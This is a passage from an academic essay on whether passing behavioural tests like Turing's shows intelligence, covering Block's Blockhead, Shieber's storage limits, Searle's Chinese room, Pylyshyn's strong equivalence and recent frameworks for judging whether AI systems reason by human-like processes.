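4. Therefore the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.

Block also concludes that intelligence depends on how a system produces its replies, because Blockhead's replies could be just like an intelligent speaker's even though Blockhead is not intelligent. He calls this view psychologism.

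Someone might object that Blockhead lacks the required capacity because it stops responding after an hour. Block replies that the programmers could prepare for a test of any fixed length, and that no person could pass a test lasting five hundred years either. Answering that people could go on forever if they had unlimited memory and never died or got bored means giving up a purely behavioural definition, because that answer refers to internal mechanisms by distinguishing a person's language ability from their memory and motivation.

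Blockhead can also imitate the timing of a person's replies. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so the table must store a delay with every character. Response times and errors are process signatures, and a big enough table can contain them all. Blockhead could therefore, in principle, pass any process-based test that relies on behaviour, as well as any performance-based test.

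### The size of the table

The table would be enormous. Suppose the interrogator types 1,000 characters using 27 symbols, the 26 letters and a space. There are 27¹⁰⁰⁰ such inputs, or about 10¹⁴³¹, but most are gibberish. Shannon estimated in 1951 that English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, so roughly 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, of the inputs look like ordinary English. Even if the table covered only those, each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would have to hold about 10²²¹ entries.

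Other ways of counting give different figures but lead to the same conclusion. Block estimates that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings for an hour's conversation of 100 sentences. McDermott allows the judge up to 500 characters per turn, using mostly the 10,000 most common words, and gets about 10³⁶⁷ possible inputs for one turn. With fifty turns, the tree would have more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ nodes.

Block answers that the machine needs to be possible only in principle. One conceivable machine that meets a definition of intelligence without being intelligent refutes that definition, even if nobody could build it. He gives the example of a definition of life that turned out to include paper clips, which one could reject without having a better definition. His reply seems right against somebody who is defining intelligence, but it has no force against somebody who claims only that the machines that pass in the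 real world will be intelligent. McDermott reports that Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot read Turing as making only the claim about real machines.

Block suggested that Blockhead might still be physically possible if matter were infinitely divisible, since a tape the size of a human head could then store any amount of information. Shieber replies that, according to work on quantum gravity, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely the matter inside divides. The limit for the whole universe is about 10¹²⁰ bits.

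### What a pass rules out

Shieber concedes that Block is right in principle, but argues that if a machine is small enough to fit inside the universe, a tester can find out by conversation alone that it is not Blockhead.

His argument has a statistical part and a physical part. The statistical part deals with luck, since random typing might produce a sensible conversation once. Suppose a tester draws k sequences of remarks at random from all possible ones, and the machine replies sensibly to more than three-quarters of those drawn. If it could handle no more than half of all possible sequences, the probability of this result would be below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. The tester can therefore infer, with a tiny risk of error, that the machine can handle at least half of the conversations nobody has tried.

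The physical part of the argument is that the universe could not store the table, or even half of it. Shieber assumes a deliberately generous limit of 10²⁰⁰ bits for the universe. A table of that size could cover only log₂ 10²⁰⁰, or about 670, characters of English, which a person can speak in under a minute. Even if the true limit were 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times higher, the table would cover only about 4,000 characters, or less than five minutes of talk.

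Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines*, shortened the limit further. A table as wide as the universe could not deliver a reply in time, because no signal travels faster than light. This constraint reduces the longest test a table could pass from about 37 seconds to 27. A machine with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre could not pass even a six-second test.

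A complete lookup table for even a brief chat would be too large to build. If an interrogator types four messages of 40 characters each, there are about 2¹⁶⁰, or 10⁴⁸, likely inputs. At the storage density Shieber considers realistic, a table with a single bit for each input would fill more than a billion Earths.

Shieber's argument assumes that the tester draws questions at random from everything an interrogator could type, but the interrogators in Jones and Bergen's experiments mostly made small talk. A far smaller table might cover most of what people usually ask. Shieber notes that a judge who adapts each question to the previous answers can learn more than one who draws at random, but a judge who asks common questions will learn less. He also warns that a transcript proves nothing to anyone except the judge, because a reader cannot tell whether the judge kept to topics the machine was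 prepared for.

The storage argument fails for a fixed list of questions. As Shieber observes, the memory needed to answer a particular sample grows only in proportion to the sample, while the memory needed for everything the tester might have asked grows exponentially. A published exam of 1,000 questions needs only 1,000 entries. So Blockhead is physically impossible for open conversation but easy to build for an exam whose questions are known in advance.

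### Dennett's practical defence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought Blockhead distracted people from the purpose of Turing's test. In a 1985 essay he complained of "interminable arguing about imaginary counterexamples" and argued that Turing had wanted to end the quarrel over definitions with a test so hard that any sceptic would accept a pass. On this view, people dismiss the test because they underestimate how much a machine must know and work out to survive unrestricted questioning. In *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett later described the test as scientific rather than behaviourist, because whatever thinking is, it should have observable effects. He compared the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which leaves no doubt about whether the ball went in.

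The comparison makes the test look better than it is. GPT-4.5 usually won with one prompt and usually lost with another, so even whether a system passes depends on the test conditions. This doesn't undermine Dennett's main point, which concerns demanding questions rather than five minutes of small talk.

Dennett did think that processing matters, however. Block credits him with proposing, at a conference in 1978, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly by a method that avoids exponential explosion, in which each extra step of a task multiplies the resources needed. Blockhead fails this condition. But Block replies that the condition concerns the machine's internal processing, so anyone who adds it has accepted psychologism. He also finds it ambiguous, because some cleverly trimmed Blockhead might qualify if a system only has to postpone the explosion until the test is over, while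 people might fail if a system has to avoid it entirely.

Shieber defends the condition as a precise way of saying that the system has not memorised its replies. He and Block can both be right, because Block asks what intelligence consists in and Shieber asks what would be good evidence of it. A tester can accept that internal processing matters and still use behaviour as evidence of it.

### Whose intelligence is it?

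Most people who hear the Blockhead example agree that the machine is not intelligent, and this premise is disputed much less than the others. Block writes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster" and that the intelligence on display is its programmers'. If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of the pun and typed it in. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and passes each one's moves to the other. The man's play is brilliant, but it is no evidence that he is good at chess.

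Block rejects the objection that all programs get their intelligence from their programmers. He argues that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would deserve credit for its own solutions, just as people deserve credit for theirs even though their parents brought them up.

McDermott agrees that a table written by people would only relay their thinking, like a recorded message. But he argues that if a program could think as Aunt Bertha does, other software could automatically convert it into a table of everything it would say in an hour. He regards this table as an optimised version of the program, equally intelligent but lasting only an hour. He thinks people judge Blockhead stupid because they look at the trivial routine that searches the table, when they should look at the table as a whole.

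This weakens the appeal to the programmers but does not show that the table thinks. Somebody could compile a table of the 8,100 two-digit products by long multiplication, and the finished table would still only look up answers. The thinking behind Aunt Bertha's program likewise happened while the software was building the table. McDermott could answer that it makes no difference when the thinking happens, but it matters to a tester who wants to know what the machine can do next, because the finished table can't work out anything its source had not already worked out.

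Block's considered view doesn't depend on the programmers either. In a footnote, he says that Blockhead would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by a cosmic accident. He considers it unintelligent because its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". He admits that he can't say much about the richness it lacks, but suggests that this may involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He is also unsure what he would say if people turned out to work like Blockhead, though he thinks psychology gives overwhelming evidence that they don't.

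### One process excluded

Block's argument for psychologism does not imply that machines must think as people do to be intelligent. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. His argument shows that at least one way of producing sensible replies is not intelligent. Many other ways could be, and the argument does not settle whether any of them must resemble the human way.

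The argument gives a tester a reason to find out whether a machine is looking up its answers, but no standard for judging a machine that isn't. Block also doubts that unintelligent processes have anything interesting in common. He suggests that a computer that predicted your replies by calculating the paths of all the particles in your body would not be thinking, although it would work nothing like a lookup table. So a tester could not draw up a short list of forbidden processes and pass everything else.

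### The Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, from his 1980 article *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, resembles Blockhead but leads to a far stronger conclusion. Searle imagines himself in a room where people outside pass in Chinese characters, and he follows an English rulebook to work out which characters to pass back. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

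Block objects to one trivial program, whereas the rulebook in Searle's room can be as sophisticated as anyone likes. Suppose a tester opened a machine and found it used exactly the algorithm of a Chinese speaker's mind, running on the same basic operations. The two would be strongly equivalent in Pylyshyn's sense, and the machine would pass the strictest process-based test of its algorithm. On Searle's view, it still might not understand anything, because he could carry out the same algorithm by hand without understanding anything. He thought understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, and that a machine might have these powers too, but not merely by running a certain program.

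If Searle is right, a process-based test can show how a machine solves a problem, but not that it understands the problem. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, links the Chinese room to people who accept that language models have passed Turing's test but deny that the models are intelligent. No finding about a model's algorithm should change the minds of those who deny its intelligence on Searle's grounds.

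Many philosophers reply that Searle is only part of the system, and that the whole system could understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. His answer assumes that nothing in his head could understand Chinese unless he did, which is close to the point in dispute. Shieber dismisses the argument as an article of faith.

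Block rejects Searle's general conclusion too, and holds that some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent. But at the end of his paper he suggested that a robot might not think even if it worked out its replies from a complete theory of your psychology. Shieber found this hard to distinguish from Searle's position, and reports that Block told him in 2002 that it went too far. Block needed to withdraw the suggestion if the details of a machine's processing are to count for its intelligence as well as against it.

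### Tables and trained networks

Like Blockhead's, a language model's replies derive from text that people wrote before the conversation began. One can also describe the model as a table, since any input of limited length gives a fixed set of probabilities for what comes next. But as McDermott points out, this is true of every digital computer that runs for a limited time, including one that reasoned exactly as a person does. Describing the model as a table shows only that it is weakly equivalent to some table, not how it works.

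A language model is too small to be a complete table. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), each stored in 16 bits, takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. That is enough for a table with one bit for each of about 2⁴⁴ inputs, which by Shieber's reckoning would cover 44 characters of English, or about nine words. A model of this size that replies sensibly to varied and unexpected questions for five minutes must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

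A language model compresses its training data. It applies the same parameters to every input instead of storing a separate entry for each, so it can give an answer, sometimes the right one, to a question nobody has asked before. Blockhead can answer only the inputs in its table. McDermott mentions a proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek to add compression to Turing's test by requiring the program to be of reasonable size. Blockhead would fail this version of the test, while a language model might well pass.

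A program could compress the table in many different ways, though. Block thought that a few small tables combined with tricks like ELIZA's might do as well in conversation as most people, who misread questions and get bored. McDermott objected that no known tricks would shrink the table much, and that anything that shrank it enough would be real progress in AI, since "one man's tricks are another man's trade". Language models have since shrunk it enough to pass, but the counting argument can't establish whether they use general methods, a huge collection of narrow ones or a mixture.

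It also does not show that a model never looks anything up. The answers to a published exam of 1,000 questions, at 1,000 characters each, take up about a megabyte, or one two-millionth of the imaginary model's memory. The model could have memorised all of them and still work out its replies in conversation. Testing a model on products of random ten-digit numbers would rule out stored answers, but a high score would not show whether the model carries digits from column to column as a schoolchild does.

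## How alike the processes must be

To test whether a machine solves problems as people do, a tester has to decide how finely to compare the two processes. In 1961 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, published one of the first detailed comparisons, using their program, the General Problem Solver (GPS). They compared GPS with people step by step, looking at which goal each pursued, which rule each tried and what each did when a rule failed.

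GPS compared its current state with its goal, picked out a difference and searched for a rule that would reduce it. If the rule did not apply yet, GPS set a new goal of making it apply. Newell and Simon gave the program and a student the same puzzle in symbolic logic, and asked the student to think aloud. The task was to turn (R ⊃ ~P) · (~R ⊃ Q) into ~(~Q · P), using only the rules on a list. In words, this means getting from "if R then not P, and if not R then Q" to "not both P and not-Q".

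The starting expression contains R and the target does not, so GPS tried to remove R. One rule lets a solver keep either half of an "and" expression and drop the other. GPS first tried keeping the left half, which eliminated Q, and then the right half, which eliminated P, so it rejected both results. The student considered the same rule and gave it up for the same reason. Both then turned to the rule that rewrites "if A then B" as "not A, or B".

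The two records also differed. The student rewrote both halves at once, while GPS dealt with them one after the other. The student later decided that rewriting the right half had been a mistake and undid it, but GPS did nothing comparable. A tester who saw only the final expressions would have missed both the agreement and the differences.

Thinking aloud is limited as evidence because, as *Constraining Functional Architecture* points out, people can do it only on slow, deliberate tasks, they leave out steps, and they sometimes make up reasons afterwards. A step that goes unmentioned may still have happened. The chapter also repeats a warning from Newell and Simon's later work against describing the steps at the wrong level of detail. If one of the steps is "find the right rule", the problem solving happens inside that step and the comparison is superficial. If the steps are too small, each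 choice looks arbitrary because the plan that explains it is at a higher level.

### Pylyshyn's evidence for the same process

Pylyshyn's strong equivalence requires two systems to have the same basic operations as well as the same steps. He called a system's basic operations and resources, such as memory, its functional architecture. GPS ran on a computer whose basic operations engineers had chosen for technical and commercial reasons. So even if GPS had matched the student's steps perfectly, that would not have shown that the two had the same basic operations.

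Pylyshyn proposed two kinds of evidence about which operations are basic. One is the relative difficulty of different inputs, which he illustrates in *What is Cognitive Science?* with an experiment that the psychologist Saul Sternberg published in 1966. People memorised a few letters, such as G, A, F and T, then saw a single letter and pressed one of two buttons to indicate whether it was in the set.

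Sternberg found that when people check whether a letter is in a memorised set, the times to answer "yes" and "no" rise equally fast as the set grows. This suggests that people check the whole set even after finding a match, although they have no sense of searching. If they checked the letters one at a time and stopped at a match, each letter added to the set would require one more check when the letter they were looking for was absent, but only half a check more, on average, when it was present. The time to answer "no" would then rise twice as fast as the time to answer "yes". Researchers still disagree about the details, but this evidence suggests that a computer that stopped at the first match would answer correctly using a different process from people's.

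The other kind of evidence is whether people's beliefs and goals can alter the operation. Alcohol, illness or long practice may change a basic operation, but learning a new fact should not change it in a way that makes sense given that fact. An operation that does change in this way involves reasoning, so it can't be basic. Pylyshyn calls such an operation cognitively penetrable.

Pylyshyn applied this test to a well-known finding about mental images. Stephen Kosslyn and colleagues had people memorise a map, picture it and move their attention from one place on it to another. The farther apart the places were, the longer people took, and many researchers concluded that mental images are laid out in some kind of inner space. Pylyshyn asked people to imagine a light going off at one place on the map as another came on elsewhere. The time they took no longer depended on the distance. He concluded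 that people in the earlier experiments had taken longer over greater distances because they knew how scanning a real map works and had imagined it accordingly.

The same mistake is possible with machines. A system may reproduce human response times because its designers or its training data supplied them. *Constraining Functional Architecture* rejects any model that merely calculates a time and reports it along with the answer, however well the times fit. Blockhead is the extreme case because its delays are stored.

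Critics of this approach say that behaviour can never reveal more than weak equivalence, since behaviour is all that psychologists observe. Pylyshyn replies that psychologists use different kinds of behaviour for different purposes. A model has to reproduce a person's answer, while the person's response time, errors and spoken comments are evidence about how they produced it. He admits that every such inference needs an assumption that could be false, for instance that more steps take more time. On a computer, a delay may just mean that a disk arm had farther to travel. He trusts the assumption when several independent methods agree. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that this is not enough, because a choice between rival models depends on regular correlations between states of the model and states of the brain, so research on models and research on the brain have to proceed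 together.

Pylyshyn's position is the stronger one when the aim is to rule out an algorithm. Sternberg's results are evidence against a search that stops at the first match, regardless of what neurons do. They are much weaker evidence that one particular algorithm is correct. Pylyshyn himself says that his criteria can show that an operation is made of smaller steps, but never that the analysis has gone far enough.

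### Between the neuron and "it reasons"

Pylyshyn himself described a dilemma that faces anyone who applies his standard to AI. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) cites his 1979 remark that a model with no restrictions needs only to compute the right function, while a model with every possible restriction would be a whole human being. It also cites an older joke by Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener that the best model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one.

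If the comparison is at the level of neurons, no digital computer can pass. Another person would fail too, because no two brains have the same wiring. Even at the level of basic operations, people differ from each other and from their earlier selves. Pylyshyn allows that practice can turn a slow sequence of steps into one fast step, so a child who used to count up 7, 14, 21 and now recalls 21 may not be strongly equivalent to the same child a year ago.

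At the other extreme, a tester might ask only whether the system takes in information and draws conclusions from it. GPS and income tax software would both pass. Such a test excludes hardly any system, whether or not people would call it intelligent.

The right level also depends on what the tester means by intelligence. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) lists five ways researchers have modelled AI on people: the structure of the brain, human behaviour, the ability to solve hard problems, functions such as learning and planning, and a general principle of rationality. Wang argues that scores from research programmes with different aims can't be compared. A researcher who copies the brain and one who looks for a general principle would disagree about which differences between a machine and people matter, even if both had a complete description of the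 machine.

### Johnson-Laird and Ragni's three steps

Researchers have proposed several standards between the two extremes. In 2023, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and the computer scientist Marco Ragni suggested that testers treat a program as a participant in a psychology experiment. *Beyond Turing*, in Communications of the ACM, describes their three-step procedure.

The tester begins with problems on which people depart from formal logic. For example, the tester tells the program that Ann is intelligent and asks whether it follows that she is intelligent or rich, or both. In logic it follows, because "A or B" is true whenever A is true. Most people say no, because nothing suggests that Ann is rich. If the program also says no, the tester asks it to explain its reasoning and checks whether the explanation resembles a person's. Finally, the tester examines the source code for components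 that match Johnson-Laird and Ragni's account of human reasoning. These include a system for rapid inferences, another for slower deliberation, and a way of adjusting the meaning of words like "or" to the context. A program that succeeds at every step counts as emulating human intelligence.

A program that gives the logically correct answer about Ann fails the test at the start, as would many logicians. The test measures whether a system's reasoning is human-like, in both its outputs and its process, so failing it is not evidence that the system reasons badly.

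The explanation adds less than it seems to. Huma Shah, who has run Turing tests, told Communications of the ACM that Turing's own test already allows questions that ask for one. A program might also have learned from text how people explain their answers, and its explanation may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. People's explanations have the same weakness, as Pylyshyn's warning about thinking aloud implies.

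The test therefore depends mostly on inspecting the program. This would work well for GPS, whose programmers wrote out its goals and rules. It works badly for a language model, because the code describes only how to multiply and add very large arrays of numbers, and any components the model has for reasoning are in the values that training gave those numbers. The list of components can also be challenged, because it comes from a theory of how people reason. If that theory is wrong, a machine that reasoned exactly as people do would fail the test.

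### Scoring structural constraints

LAPITHS, the framework of Da Pelo and colleagues, scores how closely a system's mechanisms match those in an explicitly chosen psychological theory of how people do a task. The tester uses the theory to list the mechanisms people use, called structural constraints, and gives each a weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The system scores sᵢ = 1 if it has the mechanism and 0 if it does not, even if it gets the same results in another way. The structural score is S = Σ wᵢsᵢ, and the functional-to-structural ratio is (1 − S)/(S + 0.01), where the 0.01 prevents division by zero. A system with a ratio below 1 counts as structurally plausible.

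Da Pelo and colleagues apply this to Centaur, a language model that other researchers trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. They use a game in which the player picks one of two rockets. Each rocket usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. There the player picks an alien who may hand over treasure, and the chances of treasure slowly change. A player who plans ahead and finds treasure after an unusual flight will switch rockets, because the other rocket usually goes to that planet.

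| Constraint | Weight | Centaur's score |
|---|---|---|
| Each reward immediately adjusts the estimated value of the choices | 1/3 | 0 |
| The choice of rocket combines the likely destinations with their values | 1/3 | 0 |
| Memory keeps the relevant information until the reward arrives | 1/6 | 1 |
| Memory holds only about three or four items | 1/6 | 0 |

Centaur's structural score is 1/6, so its ratio is 0.833/0.177, or 4.72. When Da Pelo and colleagues changed each weight by 30%, the ratio stayed between 3.46 and 6.97, far above 1.

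However, the result depends heavily on the scores of 0. The ratio falls below 1 once S exceeds 0.495, so a system passes if it satisfies constraints that carry half of the weight. If Centaur had scored 1 on the first constraint, its S would have been 1/2 and its ratio 0.98, a narrow pass. Da Pelo and colleagues give it 0 because its parameters stay fixed while it plays. That reason concerns the system's implementation more than its algorithm, which is what the constraint is meant to describe. The formula they use for this constraint describes how the estimated value of a choice changes after each reward, but not where the system stores that value. A network with fixed parameters could in principle keep such values in its temporary internal activity, which changes as the record of the game grows. Finding out whether Centaur does this would require examining its internal workings, since knowing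 that its parameters are fixed isn't enough.

Da Pelo and colleagues also calculate an overall score for cognitive plausibility. Half of it comes from the structural score, a quarter from the range of abilities the system covers and a quarter from how well its performance matches people's. Centaur scores 0.42. A system that met no structural constraint could score at most about 0.5, so good outputs cannot make up for the wrong mechanisms. This weighting seems right if the aim is to explain human thought.

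The framework's treatment of response times is harder to defend. It compares a machine's average time with people's, so a machine that answered instantly would get half marks for timing. Pylyshyn considered absolute speed uninformative, and Da Pelo and colleagues left timing out of Centaur's score. The framework also needs a good theory of the task. Psychologists have studied choices like those in the rocket game in great detail, but they have no comparable list of mechanisms for most of what people do, such as judging a legal argument.

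### Seven features of trying and failing

Richardson and colleagues want a standard that applies to any task and any kind of solver. They argue that Pylyshyn's strong equivalence is neither attainable nor desirable for AI, since different kinds of intelligence are valuable partly because they work differently. They rename it "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for their own looser relation, which lies between hard and weak equivalence. Seven-feature equivalence is a clearer name for their relation, because Pylyshyn used "strong" first. Two systems have it to the extent that their problem solving shows the same seven features, even if different mechanisms implement those features.

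The features belong to a single cycle in which a solver tries something, meets resistance from the material or from other people, changes its understanding of the problem if necessary, and tries again. Richardson and colleagues judged nine kinds of AI system, from simple prompting methods to agents that write code or do research. They distinguished systems that carry out a feature from systems that only display it, meaning that their output makes the feature seem present when it is not.

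| Feature | Example in people | The nine kinds of AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | An artist makes many studies for one painting | All carry it out, though some only on hard tasks |
| Extension over time | A scientist spends years on one problem | All only display it |
| Engagement with uncertainty | An expert sees that a question is badly posed | All only display it |
| Feedback from the material | A painter responds to the canvas | Seven carry it out |
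| Judgement of what is worth doing | A researcher chooses the problem | One displays it |
| Accountability to others | Colleagues challenge a paper | Four display it |
| Formation of the solver | Practice turns a student into a scientist | Three display it |

A full pass requires all seven features, and no kind of system carries out more than two. Richardson and colleagues propose audits that would put people and machines through the same tasks. In one, the tester words a problem as if it had a single answer, but leaves out information needed to determine one, and observes whether the solver notices. In another, the tester brings back a problem in a later session, removes the solver's notes, and checks whether the solver still avoids its earlier mistakes. A solver that goes through more of the process can score higher than one with a better answer. The audits are so far only a proposal and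 have no results.

The audits would have to distinguish carrying out a feature of human thinking from displaying it, which is difficult to do from behaviour alone. A system could produce false starts and second thoughts because it had learned that these impress people. The session without notes is the most promising audit because the solver can do well only if it has changed.

The standard also seems to be stricter for machines than for other creatures. Richardson and colleagues find the same cycle in honeybee swarms, ant colonies and slime moulds, which are single cells that can build efficient networks between food sources. A slime mould avoids places it has already explored by sensing the slime it left there, and they accept this as a memory stored in the environment. But when an AI agent reads back its own notes, they say it only displays extension over time, because the solver doesn't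 carry the result forward. They also accept natural selection as the source of a swarm's judgement of nest sites, but they do not credit an AI system with judgement if its objective came from a person. There may be a principled difference between these cases, but it does not follow from the seven features. Under the more generous standard, several AI systems would do considerably better.

### Many mechanisms for one ability

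Johnson-Laird and Ragni look for human components, and LAPITHS looks for mechanisms from theories of human thought. Both assume that the human process is the right one to look for. If the aim is to measure intelligence rather than resemblance to people, this assumption needs a defence. The main argument against it rests on multiple realisability, the idea that one ability can have many different mechanisms behind it:

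1. Different mechanisms can produce the same ability.
2. Intelligence is an ability.
3. If a system has an ability, it has it whichever mechanism produces it.
4. Therefore a system can be intelligent without using human processes.

The first premise is true, but it can be about materials or about procedures. Philosophers since Hilary Putnam in 1960 have used it mainly to mean that the same mental state or program could occur in neurons or in silicon. Pylyshyn agrees, pointing out that the physical events in which machines add two numbers need not share any ordinary physical property. But he still requires the same algorithm, so a difference in material doesn't by itself justify a difference in procedure.

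Different procedures can also produce the same ability, as they do in arithmetic and in choosing a home. In a honeybee swarm, scouts recruit others to the nest sites they have found and signal rival scouts to stop, and the swarm commits to a site only as evidence accumulates. A person choosing a house may also weigh the alternatives, but presumably not in this way. These abilities are narrow, however, and it is unknown how many procedures could support the whole range of human thought, because so few kinds of system have come near it.

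Block would reject the second premise as it stands, because if Blockhead has the capacity to reply sensibly and is not intelligent, then intelligence is more than a capacity for certain behaviour. A defender can repair the premise by saying that intelligence is an ability that a system exercises in one of several suitable ways. The conclusion still follows, because the revised premise doesn't require those ways to be human. Block's Martians, for example, are intelligent but don't process information as humans do.

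The third premise holds for claims about what a system can do, but some people who test for human processes are making claims about whether a system explains human thought. Da Pelo and colleagues compare AI systems with an aeroplane, which can't explain how birds fly because it flies by different mechanisms. The aeroplane still flies, and similarly, a system that fails the LAPITHS test may be a poor theory of human thought but could still be intelligent.

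### The charge of anthropocentric bias

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that people who evaluate language models often treat the human way of doing things as the only way. They call this mistake anthropocentric bias. It is the opposite of treating machines as human, and it takes two forms.

One form of the charge concerns how evaluators interpret failure. Suppose a model gets a long multiplication wrong when it has to answer at once, but right when it can write down the intermediate results. The wrong answer doesn't show that it can't multiply, any more than an adult's failure without pencil and paper would. An evaluator who concludes that the ability is missing has overlooked a condition that interfered with it. This part of the charge is hard to dispute in principle, though it can become an excuse if nobody can specify the condition and remove it. Wang makes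 a related point about the tasks themselves, arguing that it would be pointless to test a highly intelligent robot on human problems if its sensors and limits to movement were quite unlike ours.

In the other form, a model does a task as well as people do, but researchers find that it uses a different strategy and conclude that it lacks the real ability. The charge against this inference depends on the premise that a difference from people is not in itself a defect, which seems correct. If a strategy is defective, one can explain why without mentioning people. For example, picking the longest option in a multiple-choice test is a bad strategy because it fails when the longest option is wrong, and it would be just as bad if people used it.

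A critic can still treat a strategy's difference from human reasoning as evidence against it. It is reasonable to trust a newly discovered strategy less at first, because it lacks human reasoning's long record of coping with unfamiliar situations. But this is a reason to test the strategy on unfamiliar problems. If it does well on them, its difference from human reasoning is no longer a reason to distrust it.

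The charge applies only to the demand that the processes be human, so researchers can still study processes without facing it. In *The Turing Tests of today are mistaken*, Millière argues that behaviour can support only limited conclusions about intelligence, and he wants researchers to uncover the mechanisms behind that behaviour. An evaluator who follows this advice would ask what each mechanism can and can't do, rather than how closely it resembles a human one.

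### Does intelligence consist in the activity?

Richardson and colleagues give a reason to care about the process even if it need not be human. They hold that intelligence consists in trying, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of that activity. Generative models learn from finished work, which rarely records the abandoned attempts, so they can learn to produce the traces without the activity.

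Some of the support for this view comes from studies of learning. In a field experiment that Richardson and colleagues describe, secondary-school students with unrestricted access to an AI tool solved more math practice problems. When the researchers took the tool away, these students scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. In later trials with 1,222 people, a single 10- to 15-minute session with AI help reduced the number of problems that participants then solved alone.

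These results support the claim that people need to try and fail to acquire an ability, but they don't show that the ability consists in trying and failing. People learn to ride a bicycle by wobbling and falling off, but good cyclists do neither. Richardson and colleagues could reply that intelligence is what people use when they don't yet know how to do something, and that a person who always succeeds immediately is using a skill. Wang similarly calls the ability to solve particular problems "skill" or "expertise" and reserves "intelligence" for the capacity to adapt. On that definition, the activity matters much more, because a system that never revises anything can't adapt.

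The argument from training data is weaker. Richardson and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by acting and receiving feedback, contains the same loop of attempt and correction. A model trained this way has therefore done more than study finished work. But most deployed models cannot keep changing through what they do, because their parameters stay fixed between updates.

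Even if the view is right, a system doesn't have to use the human process. The bees and slime moulds are meant to show that very different mechanisms can run the same cycle. Richardson and colleagues disagree with judging a system by its outputs alone, but they can accept multiple realisability and much of the charge of anthropocentric bias.

### Practical reasons for human-like processes

People may want a machine to work as they do for reasons unrelated to whether it is intelligent. Melanie Mitchell, a complex systems researcher, told Communications of the ACM that when a computer searches vast amounts of data for a discovery, it might be better for it to form its own abstractions. But she thinks it needs to understand the world in a human way when it has to deal with people, as in driving a car.

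One advantage of a human-like process is that people can better predict its errors. A teacher who knows how children subtract can guess from a wrong answer which rule a child has misunderstood, and can predict the next mistake. Pedestrians similarly rely on knowing what a driver is likely to overlook. Matching human outputs is enough to make a machine's errors predictable in the cases testers have tried, but a human-like process gives people some reason to expect the resemblance to continue in untested cases.

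Similar processes may also make cooperation easier. A person can continue a colleague's half-finished calculation if both would use the same intermediate steps. If a machine's method has no steps that a person would recognise, its human partner can only accept the result or start again.

However, a human-like process has a disadvantage when the machine's job is to check people's work. A reviewer who reasons exactly as the author does is likely to miss the same errors the author missed, which a reviewer who reasons differently may catch. The case for human-like processes therefore depends on the job. A hospital might want them in a system that assists a surgeon but not in one that looks for errors in the surgeon's notes.

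### Several processes qualify

The arguments so far support a position between judging outputs alone and requiring human processes. Some processes disqualify a system from having an ability, however good its outputs are, but several others qualify, including the human one. In Hu and colleagues' notation, the tester need only show that the machine's computation f′ belongs to a set of acceptable computations that includes the human computation f.

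Long multiplication, for example, qualifies, and so does the identity that turns 23 × 17 into 400 − 9, if the solver can extend it to other pairs of numbers. Pylyshyn mentions that computers do arithmetic in binary, with operations that shift digits from one position to another. That method also qualifies, although almost nobody learns it at school. The table of 8,100 products does not qualify, because it cannot produce any other product, and neither does the shopkeeper's rounding, because it only gives estimates.

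There is no agreed list of acceptable processes for intelligence in general. At a minimum, it seems reasonable to require that the process can work out answers that nobody stored in it, and that it responds to the features of a problem that make an answer correct rather than to accidental clues such as the length of the options. These conditions may not be sufficient. Block imagined a computer that predicts a person's replies from the particles in their body. It arguably meets both conditions, but he denied that it would be thinking.

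Testing is harder under this position than under either extreme. A tester who compares outputs needs only the outputs, and one who demands the human process can fail the machine by finding one important difference. A tester who allows several processes has to find out which one the machine uses and then argue that it is good enough for the ability in question. Pylyshyn's methods still help identify the process. If the response times and errors point to binary arithmetic, the tester can report that the machine really multiplies, though not as a schoolchild does.

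## Inferring the process from behaviour

Psychologists can't watch a person think, so they design tasks on which different ways of thinking should lead to different behaviour. In experiments that Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard published in 1973, people saw a tilted letter such as R and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. They took longer the farther the letter was from upright. This suggests they turned the letter in their minds little by little, because a person who could judge a letter at any angle in one step would always take the same time.

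Errors and order effects can provide evidence about the process even without response times. If a person hears the digits 5, 8, 2, 9 and repeats them as 5, 2, 8, 9, they have kept the digits but lost their order, whereas 5, 8, 3, 9 suggests that they forgot a digit and guessed. People also tend to remember the beginning and end of a list better than the middle. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a player has to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. A player who keeps sorting by colour after the rule has changed from colour to something else was probably following a rule rather than judging each card afresh.

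Some tasks make people uncover information before they choose, so the tester can see what they looked at. In one, a player pays to turn over numbered tiles in two rows of five, then says which row has the higher average. Two players may pick the same row, one after turning over two tiles and the other after nine.

Each of these signatures counts only against the rival processes that the tester has thought of.

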